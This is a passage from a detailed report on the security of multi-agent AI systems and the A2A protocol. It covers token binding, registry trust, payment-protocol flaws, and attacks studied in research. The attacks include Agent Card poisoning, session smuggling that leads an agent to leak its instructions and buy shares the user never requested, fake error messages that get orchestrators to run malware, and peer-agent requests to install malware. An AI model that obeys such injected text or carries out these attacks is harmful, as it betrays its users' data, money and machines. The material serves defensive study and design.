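Audience restriction means each service rejects tokens meant for another service. It stops the attacker from presenting token A, which the quoting agent received legitimately, to the bank. It doesn't stop someone who finds token C in a log from sending it to the bank within its one-minute lifetime, because the bank is token C's intended audience.

A sender-constrained token closes that gap because it works only for whoever holds a particular private key. There are two common ways to build one.

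With DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), the credit-check agent creates a public and a private key and proves to the server that it holds the private key. The server puts a fingerprint of the public key into token C. For each request to the bank, the agent signs a short statement containing the web address, the type of request, the time and a unique number. The bank checks the signature against the fingerprint. Someone who steals only the token can't sign a new statement, and a copied statement can't be used for another address.

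With mutual TLS, the token contains a fingerprint of the certificate the agent uses to connect. The agent doesn't have to sign each request, but somebody has to issue and renew a certificate for every agent.

| What the attacker does | Does audience restriction stop it? | Does DPoP or mutual TLS stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Receives another agent's token and tries it at a different service | Yes | Yes |
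| Copies a token from a log and uses it at the intended service | No | Yes |
| Takes over an agent and tries its token at a different service | Yes | No |
| Takes over an agent and uses its token at the intended service | No | No |

Neither method is enough when an attacker controls the agent itself (last row). The attacker doesn't need to steal the key, because the agent will sign whatever the attacker has it send.

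A token exchange can also accidentally remove the protection. *Standardize act across assertion grants and JWT access tokens*, a blog post that proposes a common format for the actor field, points out that a server may accept a token tied to a key and then issue one that isn't, so the next service can't enforce the restriction.

### Proposals at the IETF and NIST

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way for a service to check the list of earlier actors. The draft defines six formats, some of which disclose the whole chain, while others disclose part of it or only the actor. It also distinguishes declared chains from verified ones. Partial disclosure is commercially useful because the supplier may not want the bank to know every firm it works with, but it also gives the bank less information for an investigation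 if something goes wrong.

*OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses the more basic problem that different kinds of token have no consistent way to represent an agent acting for a person. A server may therefore lose or misread that information when it converts one kind of token into another. The draft would give the actor field a single structure and add a label for the type of actor. The March text also covers how tokens should tie earlier actors to their keys.

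Neither draft is a standard. Individuals can submit drafts to the IETF, and a draft expires after about six months unless someone renews it. McGuinness's April version expires on November 1, 2026. Prasad and colleagues addressed their April version to one IETF working group and their June version to another, so it isn't settled which group the work belongs in.

NIST is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) asks the public how an agent should prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle work "on behalf of" someone else, and how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. The paper proposes building on existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, but does not list A2A.

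The first NIST project would cover only agents inside an enterprise, not external agents from untrusted sources. This is a reasonable place to start because one company can control all the accounts involved. But it would exclude the bracket purchase and most of the cases A2A was designed for.

The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference talk announcement (Galluzzo, 2026). NCCoE now offers a summary of them on the project's web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, and invites further comments. It has not yet published the planned practice guide, which will include an example system built in NIST's laboratories.

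### SAGA and the cost of a trusted registry

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) presents a working system in which owners decide who may contact their agents. A central service, the Provider, keeps a register of users and agents. Each agent's owner gives the Provider a contact policy and a supply of one-time keys. When another agent requests contact, the Provider checks the policy and hands over one key. The two agents use the key to set up a shared secret, and the receiving agent issues an access token with an expiry time and a maximum number of requests. They then communicate directly, without involving the Provider again until the token runs out.

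If the supplier's agents belonged to such a system, the credit firm could limit the quoting agent to, say, twenty requests an hour. An attacker who took over the quoting agent would have the same limit. But the token covers only one pair of agents, so SAGA mainly controls which agents may contact which. The credit firm would still need something like token exchange to learn that the request came from the manufacturer.

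Syros and colleagues tested SAGA with agents in different parts of the world, on scheduling meetings, submitting expense reports and writing collaboratively. They report minimal overhead and no loss in task performance. That result assumes that the Provider follows the rules, though it may watch the traffic.

Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), two of whom also worked on SAGA, drop that assumption in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*. They show that a compromised Provider could admit users without checking who they are, hand out extra keys, or discard an owner's request to shut down a rogue agent. Ordinary backup copies protect against crashes but do little against a machine that sends false information.

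The strongest defence tested runs several copies of the Provider and requires enough honest ones to agree on every operation. Its throughput for the most common requests is about 1% of plain SAGA's. Checking the Provider's logs for misbehaviour keeps about 95% of SAGA's throughput, and having special agents send test requests keeps about 85%, but both methods detect attacks rather than prevent them. A mixed design reserves the strongest protection for selected agents and can limit the delay to about twice SAGA's.

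The 1% figure may matter less in practice than it suggests, because agents contact the Provider only when they need a new token. Owners could reduce the load further by issuing longer-lasting tokens, but a hijacked agent would then keep its access for longer.

### Identity checks in agent payments

Agent payments are a good test of these ideas because a missing identity check can cost money. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (Louck, 2026), a preprint from Ariel University, examines Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), Fetch.ai's uAgents framework, and CoralOS, a server that coordinates agents and pays them in cryptocurrency. Louck counts 33 vulnerabilities, although one is a combination of three others.

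In AP2, signed documents called mandates record what the user has authorised. A program called the credentials provider checks the mandate and then issues a payment credential. In Google's Python sample code, it checks that the mandate is valid but not who is presenting it, so any agent that gets hold of a valid mandate can use it like a bearer token to obtain a credential. A list of permitted callers would fix this. The Go sample code already has one, so the flaw is in the Python program and not in AP2's design. Louck attributes three other findings to the specification itself, including a failure to enforce limits on who receives the money.

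Two of the other systems' flaws concern the address that an agent relies on:

- CoralOS asks a remote server where to send a payment and uses whatever wallet address comes back. Louck confirmed this with a rogue server, but stopped short of completing a payment.
- The uAgents library asks a central registry where to find another agent and doesn't check for a signature on the answer. In the test, it delivered a message with a dummy payment credential to an address that Louck controlled.

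CoralOS also puts each agent's secret in the URL of its requests. Louck found a secret in the server's logs 138 milliseconds after a session began and used it to enter the session. Someone who had only read the log could not have used a sender-constrained credential.

Louck reports a 100% success rate for every attack measured live. The attacks work every time once their conditions are met, regardless of the AI model, but the rate doesn't show how often a real attacker could meet those conditions. For the registry attack, Louck configured the library to use a fake registry, whereas an outsider would have to take over the real one or redirect its traffic. Almost all of the AP2 findings come from reading the code, although Louck also got responses from a running merchant server without logging in.

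Louck also built a proxy, PCAT, that sits between agents and payment services and adds the missing checks. It blocked most of the attacks it was tested on and none of 10,000 harmless requests. But 14 of the findings lie outside the traffic it can inspect, and it can only warn about secrets in web addresses. Its checks on registries and wallets work only if registries sign their answers and somebody runs an identity lookup service, which weakens the claim that no platform has to change. The evaluation is Louck's own, and the paper recommends an outside review before anyone deploys PCAT.

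Louck notified all three projects on July 6, 2026. By July 27, the date of the preprint, Google's vulnerability reward programme had declined the AP2 reports because of their tier in the programme, which doesn't settle whether the flaws are real. The other two projects had not responded.

Many of these flaws would also affect a lone shopping agent. A merchant server that requires no login accepts orders from any program that can reach it. The registry attack would not work if a person had entered the supplier's address by hand.

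### When an authenticated agent passes on a bad instruction

Now suppose that every identity check works and nobody has taken over the quoting agent. The agent reads a product sheet in which someone has hidden an instruction to put a new bank account number on all quotes, and follows it. The manufacturer receives the quote from the right agent, over an encrypted connection, with a valid token. These checks confirm who sent the quote but don't reveal that a hidden instruction changed the account number.

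Red Hat notes that A2A has no specific control against this kind of injection between agents, and suggests encryption, authentication, trusted agents and least privilege as general protection. Of these, only least privilege helps much, because the injected instruction comes through an agent that has passed all the other checks.

Louck tested a similar attack by adding false payment instructions to a description in an agent marketplace. Eight models each faced the attack 180 times, across three wordings. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash used the attacker's wallet every time, and GPT-4o did so in 68% of trials. Claude 3 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. Louck credits alignment training for the difference, but the experiment didn't vary the models' training. The attack may succeed less often against newer models, and more often if the attacker tries more than three wordings.

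Narrow scopes limit what a fooled agent can do. If the purchasing agent's token lets it request quotes but not make payments, the agent can't send money to the false account. But the account number is still on the quote, and another agent with permission to pay may use it next month. The manufacturer could add a fixed rule that payments go only to accounts on an approved list. None of the three payment systems had such a rule by default.

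Somebody has to define narrow scopes in advance, which is harder to do for an agent than for ordinary software because an agent chooses its own steps. If the scope is too tight, the agent stops halfway through a legitimate purchase, and the easiest fix is to give it more access than it needs. NIST points to newer OAuth extensions that let an agent request permission for one specific action, such as a single payment, instead of a broad category. Each request must still be decided, either by a person or under a written policy.

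Human approval can catch actions that a scope allows but the user didn't intend. The clerk might notice that the supplier's account number has changed if the screen shows it. Louck recommends showing users the payment destination for this reason. The clerk would be safer still if the screen compared the account number with the company's own records, because a summary written by a fooled agent may repeat the false explanation for the change.

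Approval also takes the clerk's time, and it becomes less reliable the more often the clerk has to give it. NIST compares the problem to attacks in which criminals send login prompts to someone's phone until the person taps "approve" to make them stop. A clerk who approves forty harmless steps a day will probably approve the forty-first without reading it. Some AI companies are working on "flight plans", where a person approves a whole series of actions at once. This reduces the number of prompts, but the clerk approves the plan before the agents have read the supplier's documents, so a changed account number should still trigger a new prompt.

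## A hostile remote agent: false cards and smuggled turns

Now suppose the attacker runs a remote agent built to deceive its clients. The agent offers credit checks, accepts logins in the normal way and follows every rule in the A2A specification. Its client is the supplier's quoting agent, which can read the supplier's stock database and its conversation with the manufacturer. The attacker can put text in front of the quoting agent's model through the Agent Card during discovery and through messages during the task.

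The hostile agent first has to get onto the quoting agent's list. The attacker could publish a card in an online catalogue, or break into an agent that the supplier already uses. *One Agent to Rule Them All*, a talk about attacks on A2A, describes another route, which is to get a user to install the malicious agent by exploiting people's trust in language models and the models' tendency to make things up.

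### How card text steers an orchestrator

When an orchestrator uses a model to choose an agent, it may build the prompt by joining the developer's instructions, the descriptions from all the cards, and the user's request. The developer intends the descriptions as facts about each agent, but anyone who writes a card also writes part of the orchestrator's prompt.

*Agent In the Middle*, by a consultant on the SpiderLabs team at the security company LevelBlue, describes a simulation with four dummy agents on one computer. One repeated text, one reported the weather, one converted currencies, and one was a rogue. The rogue's card described it as good at everything and included an instruction always to choose it. When the consultant asked the orchestrator what one British pound was worth in US dollars, the model picked the rogue.

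The model's printed reasoning described the currency converter as directly relevant and even as the most appropriate agent. But it also treated the text on the rogue's card as an instruction, and gave the rogue's supposed priority and versatility more weight than the better match. Printed reasoning isn't always a reliable account of how a model reached its answer, but here it is consistent with the result.

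The post's title promises a way to "win" all the tasks, but the evidence is a single question. The consultant doesn't name the model or give a success rate. The card also combined an exaggeration with a direct order, so the test can't show whether exaggeration alone would have worked. The difference matters for defence because a filter could search cards for orders, but a credit firm's exaggeration about its speed is hard to tell from ordinary advertising.

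An attacker who breaks into one minor agent sees only the work that agent normally gets, but the consultant suggests that the attacker might draw in work meant for the other agents by rewriting the agent's card. The attacker could then copy the users' data or return false answers, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate. The consultant compares this redirection to ARP spoofing, an old attack that redirects other machines' network traffic to the attacker's computer.

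If the orchestrator's model has tools, a card can do more than attract work. *Agent Card Poisoning*, published in March 2026 by Keysight, a maker of network test equipment, describes a simulated hotel booking. The orchestrator downloads and stores its remote agents' cards before any customer arrives. A customer then submits a name, a destination, travel dates and payment card details. The orchestrator puts the booking, all the stored cards and the available tools into one prompt, which tells its model to choose an agent and plan the steps.

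Keysight placed instructions in the description on a remote agent's card. The model followed them and planned to send the whole booking to a web address the attacker controlled, then delegate the booking to the hotel agent as usual. Each step used an approved tool in a valid way, so the orchestrator sent the data. Because the plan still included the real booking, the customer would have had little reason to suspect anything.

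The attacker may not gain much in this scenario, because a hostile hotel agent would receive the booking anyway, perhaps with the payment details. The attack would be more serious if the card belonged to an agent that had no part in the job. The orchestrator puts every stored card into the prompt, so a weather agent's card could in principle contain the same instruction. Keysight doesn't report testing this, but if it worked, a credit firm the supplier never hires could still obtain the manufacturer's order.

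The orchestrator's tools also made the attack easy, because they let the model send data to any web address and run Python code. If it had only been able to delegate tasks to addresses on a fixed list, it couldn't have sent the booking anywhere else.

Both demonstrations are simulations by companies that sell security products or services, and Keysight's article promotes CyPerf, a product that replays the attack against a customer's defences. Keysight doesn't name its model or give a success rate. The two tests show that card text can steer an orchestrator, but not how often it does. Judging by Louck's marketplace experiment, the success rate probably depends heavily on the model.

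### Extra turns between the request and the answer

A hostile agent can also have an ordinary card and wait until work begins to attack. In October 2025, Unit 42, the threat research team at Palo Alto Networks, described such an attack, which it calls agent session smuggling. The client sends a normal request. Before answering, the remote agent sends extra questions or instructions, which the client's model acts on. The remote agent then returns the answer the client expected.

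Honest agents also need extra turns. For example, a credit firm's agent may have to ask for a registration number before it can find the right company, and A2A lets it pause the task to ask. Both agents keep the conversation history, so each question can build on earlier answers. A hostile agent with its own model, unlike someone who hides an instruction in a PDF and gets one attempt, can read each reply and change its approach if the client hesitates.

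Unit 42 built two demonstrations with Google's Agent Development Kit, an orchestration framework, and connected the agents over A2A. The Japanese edition of its report, *AIエージェントが暴走するとき* (2025), lists the models and tools. The client was a financial assistant that ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro and could view the user's portfolio and profile, and buy and sell shares. The remote agent was a research assistant that ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and could search Google. Its official job was to find and summarise company news.

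In one demonstration, the user looked up their portfolio and profile and then asked for news about the AI market. The financial assistant delegated the news request to the research assistant, which asked a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. In answering them, the financial assistant gave away the entire session history, its system instructions, and a list of its tools with the inputs each one accepts. The activity log has 17 entries between the original request and the news summary.

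The other demonstration assumed that the attacker already knew which tools the financial assistant had, from public information or an earlier leak. The user's request for news again went to the research assistant, which sent extra "processing requirements" before its summary. The financial assistant followed them and bought ten shares that the user hadn't asked for.

The test screen was made for developers and shows every internal step, so anyone watching it could have seen the questions and the purchase. Unit 42 expects an ordinary chatbot to show only the final news summary. That is plausible, although Unit 42 didn't test a commercial product. The user might still notice the purchase later, when ten unfamiliar shares appear in the portfolio, but would see no similar sign that the conversation had leaked.

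Unit 42 gives no success rate for either demonstration, and when it published, it had not seen the attack used outside a test. Still, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which never followed the false payment instruction in Louck's experiment, bought shares without the user's permission in Unit 42's. The experiments differ in too many ways to prove that the conversation caused the model to comply, but they suggest that a model's good score against single hidden instructions is a poor guide to how it will handle a persistent hostile agent.

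#### Is A2A at fault?

Unit 42 states that its research "does not reveal any vulnerability in the A2A protocol itself". It blames the trust agents place in one another, which would cause the same problem in any protocol that supports a continuing conversation. It considers the risk lower when one administrator controls all the agents.

That judgement seems right. A2A could hardly forbid questions, and no message format can distinguish a credit firm that needs a registration number from one that wants the supplier's price list, so the client has to decide what to reveal. An ownership rule in the specification would, however, block the rival from entering the manufacturer's conversation.

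### Six attacks in A2ASecBench

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu et al., 2026), a benchmark published at the machine learning conference ICLR, measures how often attacks on an A2A system succeed. Its threat model describes each attacker's knowledge, abilities and goals, and covers three stages: getting an agent admitted to the system, disrupting task management, and exploiting task execution.

Three of the six attacks use a hostile remote agent:

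- **AgentCard spoofing:** The attacker publishes near-copies of a genuine card. One copy might have a different web address, while another replaces a letter in the name with a Cyrillic letter that looks the same.
- **Capability cloaking:** The agent has a harmless card but does something else when it receives work.
- **Artifact-triggered script injection:** The agent puts a script in a formatted document, which could run when the user's browser displays the document.

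In the other three, the agents are honest and the user is hostile:

- **Half-open task flooding:** The user sends many incomplete requests. The resulting tasks wait for missing details and use up the server's capacity.
- **Cycle overflow:** The user asks for two results that depend on each other, such as a hotel that suits the flight and a flight that suits the hotel. The agents keep revising both.
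- **Agent-side request forgery:** The user supplies a web address inside the remote agent's private network. The agent fetches the page with its own access rights and sends back the contents, which makes it a confused deputy.

The researchers built their test system from the A2A project's official sample code. An orchestrator delegated work to three remote agents, and all four ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers made versions for travel, healthcare and finance by changing the agents' instructions, tools and cards. They wrote 100 test cases per domain for each attack except cloaking. For cloaking, they placed one dishonest agent among the honest ones and ran ordinary tasks.

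They also repeated four attacks with NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, which filters an AI system's inputs and outputs. The ranges below cover the three domains.

| Attack | Attacker | Success rate | Success rate with NeMo Guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCard spoofing | Remote agent | 82–83% | Not tested |
| Capability cloaking | Remote agent | 100% | Not tested |
| Script injection | Remote agent | 100% | 91–94% |
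| Half-open task flooding | User | 100% | 85–91% |
| Cycle overflow | User | 100% | 66–73% |
| Request forgery | User | 100% | 23–48% |

#### What counts as a success

The spoofing result is less dramatic than it looks, because choosing at random would have produced similar failure rates. According to the prompt printed in the paper, the model had to choose one of ten cards, only one of which was genuine. A random choice would have picked a false card 90% of the time, so the models did slightly better than chance. In a separate test with three false cards and one genuine one, the attack succeeded 76% of the time, compared with 75% for a random choice. With seven false cards, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with about 88% for a random choice.

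These results mostly show that the models couldn't tell the genuine card from its copies. In some cases a person couldn't have either. One false card differed from the original only in its slightly higher version number, and the card template had no signature field. The attacker only had to publish enough copies, without making any of them persuasive.

For script injection, Li and colleagues counted a success whenever a document containing a test script reached the client agent, even if no browser ran the script. The scripts were inside Markdown code blocks, which web pages normally display as text. The 100% figure therefore means that the system never removed the script. Whether the script would harm a real user depends on the program that displays the document.

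The cloaking test used a crude deception. The dishonest agent had instructions to invent everything, multiply its numbers by between 100 and 1,000, and label its output as fabricated. The system still failed to identify it as dishonest, and the system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.85 to 0.68 in travel, from 0.87 to 0.60 in healthcare and from 0.96 to 0.75 in finance. A subtler deception would probably work at least as well, since the sample system doesn't appear to check an agent's work against its card.

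#### Does the protocol or the model decide the result?

Li and colleagues say the success of spoofing depends on the model. They tested it on Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, and Grok 4 resisted it best. They attribute the 100% success rates of the other five attacks to a lack of robustness "at the protocol level". The experiment can't establish this, because those results come from a system that used only one model. A different model might have refused to fetch an internal address, or detected that it was repeatedly revising the same hotel booking.

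The researchers also recreated cycle overflow, request forgery and script injection in LangGraph without using A2A's features, and all three attacks succeeded every time. These attacks therefore don't depend on A2A. They work when the programs around the model don't limit repeated steps, restrict which addresses an agent can fetch, or sanitize results.

The other three attacks had no equivalent in LangGraph, whose agents don't search for one another or expose a paused task to outsiders. Spoofing and cloaking need a system of published descriptions, and flooding needs tasks that can wait for more input. A2A provides both, as does the Agent Network Protocol, a similar protocol on which all six attacks succeeded at least 98% of the time. The three attacks therefore depend on these protocol features, although the model still influences which card is selected.

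Li and colleagues go further than their evidence when they conclude that current A2A deployments lack robust safeguards. They tested sample code, which shows developers how a protocol works and often lacks the protections a company would add. The tests also predate version 1.0 of A2A and used models from 2025 or earlier.

### Which defences would have helped?

The results for NeMo Guardrails don't rule out filtering, because the researchers placed the filter between the user and the system, where it could inspect the user's prompt and the final reply but not the messages between agents. It did best against request forgery, where the suspicious address appears in the prompt. A request for a cheap hotel near an airport can be part of a flooding attack, but it looks harmless on its own. A better defence would be to limit the number of unfinished tasks per user, as Li and colleagues recommend.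 They also recommend limiting how deeply agents can delegate.

If the supplier used an allowlist, a list of agents that a person has approved, the quoting agent would ignore both the unknown credit firm and any copies of a familiar firm's card. An allowlist offers less protection when an approved agent turns hostile, as in the break-in that LevelBlue's consultant imagined. The supplier can store the approved version of each card and have a person review any changes, but an agent's operator can change the agent's behavior without changing its card. An allowlist also prevents agents from hiring partners that nobody has reviewed, which is a real drawback for an open marketplace but not for a supplier that uses two credit bureaus.

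Signed cards would have helped in the spoofing test if the client already had the genuine publisher's key. A signed card can still contain an instruction aimed at the client's model. Unit 42 recommends signing cards but acknowledges that signing wouldn't stop someone from subverting a trusted agent.

Keeping card text out of the prompt would deal with LevelBlue's and Keysight's attacks more directly. The supplier's developers could write their own descriptions of the approved agents and give the model only those. They could also write ordinary code that sends every credit check to the same bureau.

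If an agent has to choose between unfamiliar agents, a separate model with no tools could read the cards and return only the number of its choice. The discovery prompt in A2ASecBench uses this output format. A hostile card could still get its agent chosen, but it couldn't make this model send a booking to the attacker, because the model can't send anything. The card text would also have to stay out of the prompt of any model that has tools. Labelling the text as "data" is a weaker solution, because a model may still follow instructions in it.

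These measures don't help once a hostile agent has been given the task. To counter session smuggling, Unit 42 proposes context grounding, in which the client records the purpose of the original request, compares each later message with it, and ends the session if the remote agent strays too far. This might well have caught an instruction to buy shares during a search for news. Clarifying questions are harder to judge because they can be on topic and still ask for private information. For example, the research assistant might ask which shares the user owns so that it can find relevant news.

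Unit 42 reports no test of context grounding, so we don't know how many attacks it would miss or how many legitimate sessions it would interrupt. The check may need a language model to compare meanings, and that model would have to read the attacker's messages too.

A fixed limit on what the client can disclose would be easier to rely on. The supplier could let its quoting agent send a credit firm the customer's name, registration number and order value, and block everything else. *Improving Google A2A Protocol* (2025) proposes stronger protection for sensitive data. According to Li and colleagues' summary, the proposal includes explicit consent, short-lived tokens and a direct path for data from the user to the service. In Keysight's example, the customer could then give the payment details directly to the hotel without the orchestrator ever having them.

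Unit 42 considers human approval the most effective defence for sensitive actions, as long as it happens outside the chat. The framework should pause the agent and show the request in a fixed part of the application or in a phone notification, so the model can't influence the wording. A user who had asked for news would then see a request to buy ten shares and presumably refuse it.

Approval wouldn't have stopped the leak in the other demonstration unless the application also treated answers to another agent as sensitive. Asking the user to approve every answer would be impractical, so a better rule would require approval only when the client is about to reveal something outside its normal limits, such as the rest of the conversation.

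Li and colleagues also suggest stronger instructions for the orchestrator, such as telling it to reject internal addresses and remove scripts. They don't report how often request forgery or script injection would succeed against an orchestrator with these instructions. Ordinary code can reject the addresses and remove the scripts without relying on a model to follow instructions.

Unit 42's last suggestion is to show users what the agents are doing as it happens. But few users would read 17 log entries to check a news summary. The supplier's security staff could make better use of the log, for instance by setting an alert for credit checks that take far more turns than usual.

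### What a malicious tool could do to a single agent

Unit 42 lists four attacks that A2A shares with MCP, so a single agent that uses outside tools already faces all of them. An attacker can hide instructions in a description, turn an approved service hostile, imitate a trusted name, or define a tool's inputs or an agent's skills to draw out private data.

Keysight's attack would work just as well against a single agent. The hostile agent only supplied a card, and a tool's description could contain the same instructions. A booking agent that could send data to any web address might leak the same customer details. LevelBlue's attack would also work if an agent had to choose among several tools for the same job. LevelBlue's consultant considers MCP less exposed because MCP tools mostly run on the user's own machine, and an attacker who can alter them has already broken in. That argument doesn't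 apply to MCP servers that other companies operate.

A malicious tool could achieve much of what session smuggling does. It could require a summary of the conversation as an input, so that the agent hands over private information in a single call. The tool's result could also contain an instruction to buy shares. Unit 42 says MCP servers can't support the full attack because they generally keep no history and don't use AI models, but a hostile operator's server could store every call and use a model to write the next result.

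The remote agent does give the attacker better cover, because follow-up questions are normal for a research assistant. A currency converter that asked about someone's shares would look odd to anyone reading the log.

Most of the attacks in A2ASecBench have single-agent versions. A tool can imitate another tool, lie about what it does, or return a script. A user can ask a single agent to fetch an internal address. A single agent can also get stuck in a loop, but its operator sees the whole loop and can limit the number of steps. If a loop runs through three companies, each sees only part of it. Half-open task flooding is the least likely to apply to a single agent, because it needs a server that reserves capacity for paused tasks.

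How much safer the single-agent purchase would be depends partly on what the credit bureau can send back. In that version, the conventional interface might return only a score and a date. A dishonest bureau could still send a false score, but it would have no field for a question or an instruction. The supplier could get much of the same protection with a remote agent by accepting only those two fields and discarding any other text before it reaches the supplier's model.

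## The same instruction from a user and from another agent

Most attacks by a hostile remote agent have a version that works on a single agent, but that version may succeed less often. A2ASecBench compared protocols, so it can't show whether it does. Some other experiments come closer to testing this. In them, one owner runs all the agents, and the attacker usually has no agent or login and can only write a file or web page that one of the agents will read.

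### A file that claims it has to be run

Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, attacked three open-source frameworks: AutoGen, CrewAI and MetaGPT. The simplest version of their attack goes like this:

1. A user asks the system to show the contents of a file.
2. The orchestrator gives the job to a file-reading agent.
3. The file contains a fake error message, which claims that the only way to see the contents is to run the file as a program.
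4. The file-reading agent reports this message to the orchestrator.
5. The orchestrator tells another agent to run the file, and the program inside gives the attacker control of the user's computer.

The file-reading agent has done its job correctly, because it reported what it found. Triedman and colleagues distinguish data, such as the contents of a file, from metadata, such as error messages and progress reports. Orchestrators use metadata to decide which agent should act next, and the attacker has written data that looks like metadata. An orchestrator can't just ignore error messages, since recovering from errors is a large part of its job.

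The main test used a web page that led the system to download a hostile file. Triedman and colleagues ran it with five orchestrators, three of them from AutoGen, and up to four models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. They made 60 attempts on each combination, using two wordings of the user's request and three of the error message. If the system was about to run the attacker's code, they stopped it and counted the attempt as a success.

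Triedman and colleagues report average success rates between 45% and 64%, depending on the orchestrator. The upper figure is probably too low. Averaging their results for individual models gives 67%, 70% and 77% for the three AutoGen orchestrators. The published averages for these orchestrators are lower and match the results of a different test, which used local files, so someone seems to have swapped two columns. Individual results range from 2% for Gemini 1.5 Flash in MetaGPT to 100% for GPT-4o-mini in one AutoGen setup.

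The researchers then had the user ask openly for the same harmful action. GPT-4o refused 72% of the time and never carried it out. In the web attack, the same model ran the attacker's code in 58% to 90% of attempts. The contrast was weaker for the Gemini models, which never refused the open request and completed it about 40% of the time. Three older prompt injection texts, placed in material the agents read, almost never worked.

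Triedman and colleagues show that multi-agent systems can be hijacked, and conclude that they have found a new kind of weakness in these systems. But they did not run the test on a single agent, and a lone agent that could both read and run files might have believed the same fake error message. The open request and the error message also differed in wording as well as route. The request asked for something plainly harmful, while the error message made running the file look like a routine step.

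### The same command by three routes

Lupinacci and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, compared the routes more directly. They tried to get models to install malware on a test machine in three ways:

- **From the user:** The request goes straight to an agent that can run commands.
- **From a document:** The command is in white text on a white page. The agent finds it while looking up the answer to an innocent question.
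- **From a peer:** One agent reads the document and asks a second agent, which can run commands, to carry out the instruction.

The paper's figures changed a lot between versions. The earlier version covered 17 models, and the current one covers 18, including models from the GPT-4, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families, with six prompts tried on each.

| Source of the command | Earlier version: models that ran it | Current version: models that ran it at least once | Current version: share of all attempts that worked |
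|---|---|---|---|
| User | 7 of 17 (41%) | 17 of 18 (94%) | 74% |
| Document | 9 of 17 (53%) | 15 of 18 (83%) | 58% |
| Peer agent | 14 of 17 (82%) | 18 of 18 (100%) | 81% |

In the current headline figures, a model counts as vulnerable if any of the six prompts worked. More prompts give each model more chances to fail, which probably explains part of the increase. Documents also went from being more effective than direct requests to being less effective.

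The last column, which adds up the detailed results in the paper's appendix, makes the gap between users and peers look much smaller. Only six of the 18 models ran the malware for more prompts when a peer asked than when a user did. Five ran it for fewer, and seven showed no difference.

However, the biggest increases were in models that mostly resisted the user. Claude 4 Opus complied with two of the six prompts when they came from the user and five when they came from another agent. Claude 4 Sonnet went from one to four, and Llama 4 from none to four. So a company that chooses a model because it refuses harmful requests from users shouldn't assume that it will refuse them from another agent.

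Lupinacci and colleagues say that models apply different security policies depending on who gives an instruction, not on what it contains. Their experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of who gives the instruction, because the wording and system prompts also differed. The user's prompts contained many warning signs, such as demands to act immediately without asking permission, whereas the second agent received the command without that text. The second agent's system prompt also told it that other agents would invoke it "to complete specific operations". A fairer test would have given the user's agent an equally calm request and an equivalent system prompt.

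### What happens with newer models?

The models in both studies are now old, so their success rates may not hold for newer models, which are better at resisting ordinary prompt injection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made over 271,000 attempts against agents built on 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% by model. To succeed, an attack had to cause a harmful action and hide it from the user, so these rates aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones.

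*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that fewer than 1% of attacks reused from a public red-teaming arena now succeed against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. But even the most robust models in the study still failed against an attacker that kept adapting its text to them.

The closest test of delegation on current models involves false information instead of malware. *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) tested two commercial coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, which can both hand work to sub-agents that run on cheaper models. Claude Code used Opus 5 as the orchestrator and Haiku 4.5 as the sub-agent, and Codex used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra in the same roles.

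The researchers wrote 180 short fictional records, each with a question such as who had designed a certain agreement. They left the genuine record in the files and added forged ones with a different answer. A careful reader could spot a forgery because it was dated before the record it supposedly corrected and lacked the reference line that every genuine record had. An equivalent in the bracket purchase would be a forged letter in the manufacturer's files giving a new bank account for the supplier.

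The table shows how many of the 180 questions each arrangement got wrong because of the forgery.

| System and forgery | Strong model alone | Cheaper model alone | Strong model with cheaper sub-agent | Strong model with equally strong sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, forged expert's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, forged expert's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

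The last column shows that adding a second agent did almost no harm when it was as capable as the first, so the problem in this test was using a cheaper, less capable agent as the reader. Delegation caused no errors when the files contained no forgeries.

Whether several agents are less secure than one therefore depends on which single agent a company would otherwise use. In the second row, delegating to Haiku 4.5 raised the number of errors from 1 to 75 compared with using Opus 5 alone. For a company that could only afford Haiku 4.5, putting Opus 5 in charge reduced errors from 136 to 75. In all three rows, the combined system did at least slightly better than its weakest agent alone, although Wang and Mannby describe a system's safety as that of its weakest agent.

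Wang and Mannby also report that strong models made only two errors in 1,080 trials without delegation. That figure leaves out the forgeries that also fooled the strong models. When the forgery was a notice correcting an earlier record, Opus 5 working alone got 31 of 180 questions wrong, and GPT-5.6 Sol got 172 wrong. When the researchers removed the two clues from that notice, both models failed almost every time. They acknowledge that delegation only makes a difference when the strong model would have caught the forgery and the weaker one misses it.

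The study also included planted explicit instructions, which the models resisted everywhere they were tested. It therefore shows that a false record can get past a model that rejects an obvious command, but not that a 2026 model would install malware because another agent asked.

### Why would a second agent make a difference?

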